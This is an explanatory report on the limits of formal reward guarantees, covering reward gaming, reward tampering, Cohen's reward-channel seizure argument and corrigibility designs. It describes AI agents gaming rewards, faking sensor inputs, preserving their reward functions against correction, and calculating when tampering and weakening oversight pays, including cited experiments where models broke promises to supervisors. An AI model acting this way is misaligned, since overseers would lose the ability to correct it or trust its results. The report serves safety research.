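# Whether formal reward specifications can guarantee safety, given how their inputs are defined and measured

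## What does a formal reward guarantee say, and what goes into it?

A formal reward specification is a mathematical rule that scores an AI agent's actions or the situations they bring about. Engineers build or train the agent to maximise this score. AI safety researchers have proved theorems about some of these rules. A typical theorem gives conditions under which an agent that maximises the score has no reason to disable its off switch or interfere with the people who correct it.

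The theorems are about variables in equations, but people need real switches to work and real messages to be true. A theorem therefore helps them only to the extent that its variables match those facts while a capable agent acts on the world. That depends on how the designers define and measure the variables, and on whether the agent can interfere with the measurement.

### Agents, states and rewards

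Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state.

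The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as (S, A, T, R):

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward function, the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

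A policy π: S → A picks an action for every state, and an optimal policy π* maximizes the expected sum of rewards. "Markov" means that the next state and reward are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in, but a robot navigating an office building does not always know, because many corridors look alike. Kaelbling and colleagues model such cases with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a set of observations Ω and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The agent keeps a belief state b, where b(s) is the probability it assigns to being in state s, and its policy maps b to an action.

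The reward function in this model takes the true state as its argument, although the agent never sees that state. This causes no problem in the mathematics, but in an office building someone has to compute the reward from sensor readings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) identifies the gap between the true state and those readings as one source of unwanted behaviour. Its example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can earn that reward by closing its eyes.

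Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the basic model with a gridworld, a small board of cells on which the agent occupies one cell and moves to its neighbours. The board holds rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The agent pushes a stone by walking into it from the next cell, and at each time step t it receives

R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

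Suppose the diamond enters the goal area at step 5 of a ten-step episode and stays there alone. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step from 5 through 10, for a total of 6. If a rock had been beside the diamond throughout, the total would have been 0.

According to Everitt and colleagues, treating a real situation as an MDP assumes discrete time steps, a well-defined state and action at each step, an agent free to choose its actions, the Markov property, and transition probabilities that stay fixed over time. They consider these assumptions fairly mild, since a designer can make the time steps very short and, if necessary, define the state as the physical state of the whole universe. They question the further assumption that a designer can attach rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. They therefore distinguish the intended reward, which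 the designer would give for what happened, from the observed reward, which the agent receives.

Sutton and Barto's chapter deliberately places the reward computation outside the agent, because that computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a rule for drawing the boundary in a model, and hardware may not enforce it. Amodei and colleagues point out that something physical, perhaps a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute even the score of a board game, and an agent able to affect enough of its surroundings could tamper with it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the problem more generally. A person playing a video game sits outside the game and affects it only through the controller, whereas a robot is made of the same kind of parts as the world it acts on, and no fixed set of input and output channels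 separates the two.

### From a diamond to a number

If a warehouse owner built a physical version of the gridworld, with a robot, some stones, a marked-off floor area and an overhead camera, the number of diamonds in the goal area would pass through four links before it became a reward.

The first is the named quantity, the actual diamonds lying on the actual patch of floor. It can be the wrong quantity to begin with. If the owner wants stones fit for sale, a cracked diamond in the goal area satisfies the specification and leaves the owner with nothing to sell. (This is one form of what later sections call the requirement gap, the difference between what people want and what they specify.)

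The next input is the state description. The gridworld has two labels for stones, "rock" and "diamond", and places each stone in exactly one cell. The designer must label a glass imitation as one or the other, and a diamond resting on the boundary line has no correct cell. The description doesn't include cracks, so no theorem about this model can distinguish a policy that cracks diamonds from one that does not.

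The measured variable is the reading used in place of the state. Here, it is the camera's count. The count can be wrong if the light is bad, if one stone hides another, or if a picture of a diamond is taped to the lens. Everitt and colleagues include this last possibility in a later version of the gridworld.

The last part is the computed reward, which a program produces by subtracting one count from the other. If a programmer swaps the two counts by mistake, the robot is rewarded for filling the goal area with rocks. A correct program can also change later, through an update or because the robot finds a way to alter it.

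In the simulated gridworld these breaks cannot occur separately, because a diamond there is just a label in a cell that the program reads directly. A clean run in the simulator is therefore evidence about the subtraction and the agent's planning, but not about cameras or glass.

Social scientists have worked with a similar chain for decades. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt it to the evaluation of AI systems. They begin with a "background concept", the loose cluster of meanings people attach to a word such as "demeaning". An explicit definition narrows this to a "systematized concept". Instruments such as annotation guidelines or classifiers then apply the definition to produce measurements. The framework separates two questions that people tend to confuse: whether the definition captures what they meant, and whether the instrument captures the definition. Wallach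 and colleagues add that an instrument shown to be valid in one context may not be valid in another, so its users have to recheck it whenever the context changes. This is harder to do for a reward, because the agent's own actions keep changing the context.

### Guarantees are conditional theorems

A conditional guarantee has the form "if assumptions A hold, every optimal policy has property P". The gridworld is simple enough to prove one in full. Assume that

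1. the reward at every step equals the real number of diamonds minus the real number of rocks in the goal area;
2. the goal area starts empty;
3. moves never fail, and some sequence of them pushes the diamond in before the episode ends, without ever pushing in a rock.

Then every optimal policy brings the diamond into the goal area. A policy that never does so collects at most 0, since rocks only subtract, while the sequence in the third assumption collects at least 1.

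The proof is correct, but it can still fail the warehouse owner in two ways. First, an assumption can be false. If the reward comes from a camera and a picture of a diamond counts as a diamond, a robot can collect positive reward without touching the real stone. The proof's first assumption is then false, and its "at most 0" no longer holds. Theorems about learning agents often make a less visible assumption, that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Demski and Garrabrant call this realizability. It fails for real machines because an agent much smaller than the world that contains it cannot hold a complete description of that world.

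The guarantee also assumes that the policy is optimal. Training produces policies that are good but not optimal, and a theorem about optimal policies need not apply to them. Demski and Garrabrant raise the possibility of a system that is safe if it learns human values very precisely but becomes less aligned with them as the approximation gets worse.

The other way to fail is to choose a property P that is too weak. An agent can satisfy "brings the diamond into the goal area" while smashing whatever stands in the way. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase in its path.

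A subtler case comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built at DeepMind. Each has a visible reward R and a hidden performance function R*, which scores what the designers actually wanted. In one environment, the agent's route crosses a tile that stops it half the time, and a button off to the side disables the stopping mechanism. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the environments to text and gave them to language models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the hidden score, about the estimated maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked straight into it, and on being stopped concluded that it had picked the item up. The model met the criterion, but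 there is no reason to expect it to leave the button alone once it understands what the tile does.

### Gaming and two kinds of tampering

When the observed reward differs from the intended reward, the cause may be the reward rule itself, a change someone made to it, or the readings it takes as input.

Gaming means earning reward through a flaw in the specification without changing the reward rule or its inputs. In the boat race of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile moving clockwise. The designers want it to complete laps, but stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile earns as much as going round the track. Çağatan and Zhao recorded GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, settling into this two-cell loop late in an episode, and its reasoning included a remark that it had been oscillating. It averaged 12.66 on the hidden score, compared with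 48.42 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps.

Their prompts did not describe the task, and confusion about the goal explains a good part of the poor scores, but not all. They tested this by explicitly instructing another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. The instruction raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without it.

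Reward-function tampering means changing the rule that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which makes the reward function always return the maximum. There is less evidence of tampering in real systems than of gaming. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases in the held-out environments, and harmlessness training did not remove the behaviour. The review cautions that such an artificial curriculum may have no natural counterpart.

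Input tampering changes the relation between the world and the readings but leaves the reward rule unchanged. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination without driving there. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes an environment where the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and stepping into a bucket makes all the plants look watered while they continue to dry out. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward there and 3.41 on the hidden count of watered plants. Nobody had told the model what the bucket did, so the gap is better evidence that the two scores diverge under ordinary play than that the model intended to fool its sensor.

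An agent can change its readings harmlessly, as when it turns its head and changes what its camera shows. Everitt and colleagues count a change as input tampering only when it takes the relation between the task and the reading outside the range the designers intended. Their definition of reward-function tampering also depends on the designers, who must specify which part of the environment is the reward function and what the agent may do to it. A bare MDP specifies neither, so the mathematics alone can't determine whether an agent has tampered.

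Researchers use these terms loosely. Amodei and colleagues call all three failures "reward hacking", and Leike and colleagues call the tomato example "reward gaming". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases by whether the reward was flawed or the environment was too loosely constrained, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Separating the three failures is still useful because they need different remedies. For example, a better rule would fix the boat race but would not help a car with a faulty GPS receiver.

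### Reading a causal influence diagram

Many of the theorems about tampering rely on causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information available to the agent when it decides.

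In the gridworld diagram, an arrow runs from the first action A₁ to the next state S₂. Arrows from S₂ lead to the reward R₂ and to the state S₃, which leads to R₃.

An instrumental goal is something an agent brings about because it leads to more reward. Everitt and colleagues require that the agent be able to cause the event and that the event raise the observed reward. In the diagram, this appears as an unbroken chain of arrows from a decision through the event, X, to a reward. Moving the diamond qualifies, since its position is part of S₂. The brightness of the warehouse skylight may affect the camera, but no arrow runs from the robot's actions to the brightness, so influencing it cannot be an instrumental goal. Breaking a vase on the floor is not one either, because the robot can do it but nothing leads from the vase to the reward.

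In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved this criterion for diagrams with one decision. Their main safety example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so a path runs through the opinions and the system may have an incentive to shift them. If the designers instead reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, both the path and the incentive disappear.

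When applied to a particular system, the criterion can prove that an instrumental goal is absent but not that one is present. If the diagram has no path through X, there is no incentive on X, whatever the probabilities are. If there is a path, the theorem establishes only that some set of probabilities fitting the diagram produces an incentive on X. The system's actual probabilities may be different, because an arrow means that one thing can depend on another, not that it does.

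If every path from X to a reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent may still have a reason to influence X, but only to make X more informative. For example, a robot might wipe its lens to steer better. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes these incentives for better information from incentives for direct control.

*MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which each action earns only an immediate reward and an overseer's approval score. It proves that, when choosing an action, the agent has a control incentive on the next state and on those two scores, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner has incentives on all of them. The proof applies the criterion by checking paths, and it also shows that the guarantee would fail if the overseer waited to see how things turned out before giving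 approval, because later states would then affect the score and restore the paths.

Even a correct diagram leaves some harms out. *Agent Incentives* notes that its criterion does not cover side effects, so every optimal policy may break the vase even though no policy has an incentive to. The word "goal" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes these incentives from intention. The incentives concern whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, while intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. The paper shows that the two share graphical criteria. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) observes that the incentive results covered a single agent making a single decision, while many proposals for safe AI involve several agents. Choosing one policy for a whole MDP counts as a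 single decision, so the results can apply to the gridworld.

The most demanding requirement is knowing the causal relations that the diagram represents. *Agent Incentives* treats this as partly manageable, because many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. But leaving out an arrow also makes a claim, that one thing does not directly affect another. In the diagram of the plain gridworld, no arrow leads from the agent's actions to the rule that computes R. In the warehouse, that rule is a program on a computer. If the robot can reach the computer, an accurate diagram needs that arrow, which completes a path from the robot's actions through the reward rule to the reward.

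## Why would an agent change what its reward measures?

A robot can tamper with its reward if it can reach the camera or computer that determines it, but it also needs a reason to do so. The argument that a capable reward maximiser would have such a reason began with idealised agents, and its main critics doubt that it applies to trained neural networks.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what four kinds of agent would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. All four are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected score. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what a scoring rule would lead an agent to do if planning ability were no obstacle. According to *Delusion Box*,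 Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and Ring and Orseau built a means of doing so into their model.

Their "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d, which the box applies to the environment's output oᵉ before the agent sees it:

o = d(oᵉ).

At the start, d passes everything through unchanged.

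A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau work out how confident it must be that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r̄ the reward it expects per step if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes that honest work earns the full 1 in any world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

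P > 1/(2 − r̄).

That is a probability of two thirds for an agent that expects 0.5 from honest work, and about 91% for one that expects 0.9.

Suppose a goal-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 when its observations match a goal, and the reward's value halves with every step of delay. If the agent could fake the observations in 3 steps but would need 10 to achieve the goal, trying to fake them is worth at least as much as achieving the goal when faking has at least a 1/128 chance of working. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input, so it replaces its inputs with predictable ones.

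Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It scores well when its observations rule out many of the environments it considered possible, and it can't learn much about the outside world from the output of a program it wrote itself. The other three agents are scored on their inputs regardless of what caused them, so a forged input scores as well as a real one.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. That goes well beyond showing that such an agent would avoid the delusion box. The agent's score counts information but nothing else that people need, and the agent must still stop the environment from altering its program.

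Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can change. Once a reinforcement learner has set its box to 1, a change to its code is the main way it can lose reward, so anyone able to edit that code is a threat to its reward. In a simplified case, where the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that sets the reward to 0, the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code. Ring and Orseau offer these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident that it has a box. They don't explain how an agent trained on ordinary work would come to see its reward as something it could forge.

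### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent learning its goal from observations can never separate the message from what it is about. Cohen explains the reasoning in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

Suppose a magic box shows, as a number between 0 and 1, exactly how good the world is. This removes the problem of choosing the right quantity to reward. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions lead to reward.

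Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- Reward equals the number on the box. (Cohen calls this the distal model.)
- Reward equals the number the camera sees. (This is the proximal model.)

They agree on all past data because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so more training of the same kind won't separate them.

The agent can test the box model against the camera model with a sheet of paper. It writes a different number on the paper and holds it in front of the lens. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box model. No experiment could refute the camera model in the same way, because every reward that reaches the agent comes through the camera.

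One of the interviewers suggests that the designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and press a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that the button press is just another signal, so a slightly longer hypothesis would still fit, in which reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody has pressed the button. Cohen would like someone to investigate whether repeating this process could make the camera model so complicated that the agent would never consider it, but the examples don't rule the model out.

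An agent that has settled on the camera model does best by keeping a high number in front of the lens for as long as possible. The interviewer asks why it would not do something more modest, such as changing a value in its own memory. Cohen answers that people would notice and switch it off the next day. If the agent cares about a million years of reward, even reducing its risk of losing control from one in a million to one in ten million is worth extra effort. In this argument, a small fault in a measurement therefore gives the agent a reason to take power from people.

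### The assumptions and the ways out

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* sets out the six assumptions behind this conclusion. In plainer words, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
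3. It does not begin with a strong bias against the camera model.
4. It can find a cheap way to test the two models against each other.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. Here, that means gaining lasting control of the reward channel.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win. The opponents here are the people trying to stop it.

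Most proposed solutions reject one of these assumptions. Pessimistic agents judge each plan by the worst outcome they consider plausible, so they don't run tests in the way the second assumption requires. A quantiliser, which picks at random from the better actions a human might take instead of choosing the single best one, also avoids that assumption. Cohen worries that picking this way would limit what a quantiliser can achieve.

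The argument doesn't apply to a chess program because the third assumption fails. For an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a far shorter hypothesis than one involving planet Earth, a computer and the memory cell that records the result. This protection weakens as the agent's work requires it to understand cameras and computers. Cohen adds that very advanced agents could find useful toy problems for themselves, so their operators would gain little by confining them to one.

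The fourth assumption doesn't hold for short-sighted agents, because a test uses up a large share of the time they care about. It also doesn't hold for an agent that knows it has stopped receiving rewards, because it can no longer run a test. Cohen expects this second kind of agent to hedge by protecting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while also trying to raise the number on the box.

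Physical containment targets the fifth assumption. Cohen's version seals the agent in with a human operator for each episode, with tripwires that end the episode if the seal is in danger. Cohen lists no design that violates the sixth assumption, and treats doubt about it as doubt that AI will ever become that capable. The argument does not apply to pure imitation learners, because they copy people and do not plan for reward.

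An escape from the argument has to work for every dangerously capable agent, because one failure could be disastrous. Cohen's personal estimate is a 10% chance that all such agents built without attention to the argument would happen to break at least one of its assumptions, and Cohen describes this figure as deliberately optimistic.

### When tampering pays

Whether tampering is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step. Tampering earns nothing for 5 steps, while the agent gets control of the camera, and 1.0 per step from then on. Over H steps, honest work earns 0.9H and tampering earns H − 5, so tampering wins when

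H − 5 > 0.9H, or H > 50.

At exactly 50 steps both earn 45. At 1,000 steps the totals are 900 and 995.

Suppose honest work earns r per step, out of a maximum of 1, and tampering takes c steps during which the agent earns nothing. Tampering then earns more in total only if the agent runs for more than c/(1 − r) steps. This threshold rises with r, and an agent that already earns the maximum has nothing to gain by tampering.

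The risk of detection affects this calculation more. If the overseers catch the agent with probability p at the end of the 5 steps and shut it down permanently, tampering gives a higher expected reward when (1 − p)(H − 5) > 0.9H.

| Change to the example | Tampering pays beyond |
|---|---|
| None | 50 steps |
| Tampering takes 20 steps | 200 steps |
| Honest work earns 0.99 | 500 steps |
| 5% chance of permanent shutdown | 95 steps |
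| 50% chance of a return to honest work | 95 steps |
| 10% chance of permanent shutdown | never |

A 5% risk of permanent shutdown deters this agent as much as a 50% risk of having to earn reward honestly again. At a 10% risk of shutdown, the agent never benefits from tampering, because it would be risking all its future honest reward to increase that reward by one ninth.

That result holds only if the agent can't affect the risk. Suppose it could reduce the chance of shutdown from 10% to 2% by spending 50 steps on tampering instead of 5. Tampering would then earn more reward than not tampering if the agent's horizon were longer than about 612 steps. An agent with a long horizon therefore has time to tamper carefully, and it has a reason to weaken human oversight.

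The example also assumes that the agent knows tampering works. To find out, the agent may have to give up some reward, which is why the second and fourth assumptions matter. Suppose a safe test takes one step and earns nothing, and the agent gives the camera model only a 1% chance of being true. The test isn't worth the 0.9 in lost reward over 100 steps, but it barely is over 1,000, since a 1% chance of gaining 94.9 is worth 0.949.

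Many reinforcement learners have no fixed horizon and instead multiply the value of reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. In the original example, such an agent tampers if γ⁵ > 0.9, which requires γ to be above about 0.979.

An agent's incentive to tamper with its reward depends on the horizon it actually plans over. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that an AI seeking the return on a single action may be less likely to take over than one seeking reward across a whole episode, and would be just as useful. In the example, the agent's horizon is one step and it never gains by tampering. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions and is easier to defend against than an AI scheming for control of the world. It still expects enormous risks from wildly superhuman reward-seekers.

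### Do trained agents aim at reward?

So far, this report has defined the agent as a reward maximiser. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training does not normally produce such an agent. By Turner's test, a "reward optimizer" reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

The objection starts from how reward works in the training methods Turner has in mind, where it adjusts the network to make whatever computation led to the reward more likely to happen again. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognising and moving rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of button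 presses. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would retrain the robot to pursue a different goal.

Convergence theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that these theorems don't apply here because they require the learner to explore far more than any real system could. For example, a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

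Turner also argues that selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as a clean floor. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly pursue other things. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without having it plan through a learned model of the world.

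Cohen replies with a task in which habits are not enough. An agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what produces reward in that game and then do more of it. Cohen considers this deliberate reward optimisation, and argues that an agent that has learned the strategy would at least consider using it elsewhere. Cohen also rejects the comparison with people, arguing that because they have many inborn drives, their lack of interest in pure reward shows little about a system whose goals come entirely from reinforcement.

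The video games support the first assumption well, since a capable agent probably needs hypotheses about where reward comes from. They are weaker evidence about how the agent will act on those hypotheses. People learning a new game also watch the score to find out what counts as success, but most never try to edit the score file.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this question directly. A system that follows its grader (the process that scores it) usually behaves the same as one that follows its developers, because the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell these apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, these preferences were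 reversed. The researchers kept these claims out of the prompt, where a model might treat them as a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run for capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's preferences also tended to influence the model more as training went on, while its behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little.

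This is hard to reconcile with the view that training does not make reward one of a system's motives, but it doesn't establish Cohen's conclusion. The models followed what they had learned about the grader but had no chance to alter it in the promise test. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) lists measuring the second kind of motive as an unsolved problem.

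More recent debate concerns what kind of reward-seeking this is. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* (2026) separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but argues that many of their bad habits in everyday use are reflexes, because they continue after the user has made clear they are unwelcome. A reflex might make a model repeat a tampering trick that worked in training, but it would not lead the model to devise a new one, such as holding a sheet of paper in front of an unfamiliar camera.

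### Optimal policies and trained networks

This dispute does not affect theorems about optimal policies. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its users and take control of its reward, but doubts that real training leads towards AIXI. If tampering brings the most reward in a model, the optimal policy in that model tampers. Anyone who wants to prove that optimal policies are safe has to rule out that case in the assumptions, for example by shortening the horizon or changing what the reward depends on.

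A guarantee about a trained network also requires that the network maximise the reward in the theorem, and Turner disputes that premise. Suppose a proof shows that every optimal policy leaves the off switch working. If the network isn't a reward maximiser, it may not try to tamper with the switch's sensor, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it to leave the switch working. Turner accepts this consequence and advises researchers to study what training builds inside the network instead of looking for objectives that are safe to maximise.

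Designers who want to keep the proof must show that their network comes close to maximising the reward, but the closer it comes, the more Cohen's argument applies to it.

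## Can an agent be designed to have no reason to tamper?

Cohen's argument and the delusion box both concern agents that maximise the reward they will receive. Everitt and colleagues change what the agent maximises so that tampering no longer raises its score. They prefer this to isolating or encrypting the reward process because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences. This section covers their designs that change how an agent scores the future, and the next covers those that make the reward depend on something the agent cannot influence.

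### A gridworld with a rewritable reward

To study reward-function tampering, Everitt and colleagues add a user and two reward parameters to the rocks-and-diamonds board. The reward at step t becomes

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile, which flips the value when the agent stands on it. The user wants diamonds, but the designers mistakenly start the episode with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. When the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both values. This tile lies on the direct route to the stones, so the agent must detour to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues count the detour as tampering, just like stepping on a parameter tile, because it stops the user from fixing the reward.

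The board holds one diamond and two rocks. Suppose the agent can push any of them into the goal area. Once the stones are in place, three possible plans score as follows at each step:

| Plan | Observed reward | Score under the initial function | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the diamond parameter, push in all three stones | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user, push in both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
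| Pass the user, push in the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner flips the diamond parameter and pushes everything into the goal area, which leaves the user worse off than if the area were empty. The causal influence diagram now has a path from the agent's actions through the reward parameters to the reward, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper.

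### Scoring the future with today's reward function

At step k, an ordinary agent compares plans by the total

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), for t = k+1, …, m,

where m is the last step and Θ_t stands for the reward parameters in force at step t. Current-reward-function optimisation replaces this total with

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), for t = k+1, …, m.

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent still predicts what each plan would do to the world, but it scores every predicted state with its current function. Θ_k is set before the agent acts at step k, so no action can change it. In the table, the agent now uses the scores under the initial function. Diamonds are worth nothing under that function, even if the diamond parameter is flipped, so the agent has no reason to use the tile. The initial function also contains the designers' mistake,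 so the plan that scores best under it is the worst one for the user.

To plan in this way, an agent must be able to submit an imagined state to the reward function and get a score back, rather than only receive a number at each step. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, called this a slight change to the usual set-up. They expected most algorithms that plan through a model of the world to be fairly easy to convert, and model-free algorithms to be harder.

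They nevertheless tested a model-free version, on a board where words spell out the reward rule and the agent can push the words around. The redesigned agent learned to predict the number of rocks and the number of diamonds in the goal area, and the current rule determined which it maximised. An ordinary learner soon found that it got more reward by pushing the reward word and collecting rocks, which were more plentiful. The redesigned agent got less observed reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. This was an easy case because the designers had listed both possible goals in advance and trained a separate predictor for each.

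### Agents that plan for a change of goal

A current-reward-function agent's goal can change. If someone edits the parameters at step 5, the agent scores its plans with the new function from then on, and it may start removing the rocks it has just pushed in. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to plan when its reward function can change.

A *time-inconsistency-considering* agent takes the change to its reward function into account. It works backwards from the last step, determining what it would do in each state under each possible reward function, and then chooses its present action. If it visited the user, the correction would lead it to push in the diamond, which its present function scores at −1 per step instead of 2. It therefore takes the detour, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. Under assumptions set out below, Everitt and colleagues show that the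 only instrumental goal this agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it, whether the function is right or wrong.

A *time-inconsistency-ignoring* agent plans as though all its later actions will serve its current reward function, even though they may not. The idea comes from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt. This agent also sets out to gather rocks. It has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function, so it has no reason to avoid the user. A detour would waste steps, so it walks over the user's tile, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

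The good outcome depends on where the user stands. If the user were in a far corner, the same agent would push in rocks until the episode ended, because it has no reason to seek a correction either. It would also step on a parameter tile that lay on its shortest route. In the word-pushing experiment, the redesigned agent could push the reward word by accident and would then start maximising rocks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this as a risk of self-modification "via indifference". It attributes the finding to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), which formally models agents that can choose their next utility function through their actions.

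Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between these agents to the designer, who must decide whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers may also make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions it goes on to take, naturally plan for changes to the reward function, while Q-learning, which assumes that the best available action will follow, may ignore them.

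### Rewarding an agent for accepting corrections

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a design for agents that know their goal may change. Each action comes with a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives through an approved channel, and refusing costs nothing. The agent therefore never gains by paying to block updates in some other way. The reward for an action a is then

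Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses,

where Q(s, a, refuse) is the long-run value, under the original goal, of taking action a in state s and refusing updates, and δ is a small bonus.

Suppose the agent in the gridworld with the interruption tile and the button that disables it can also refuse to stop. Under its original goal, the direct route is worth 10 if it refuses and 5 if it complies, and the detour to the button is worth 8, so it goes straight ahead and refuses. If the designers only forbid refusal, the detour becomes the best plan. With Hudson's reward and a bonus of 0.1, the direct route scores 10 if the agent refuses and 10.1 if it complies, while the detour scores at most 8.1. The agent therefore goes straight ahead and stops if asked.

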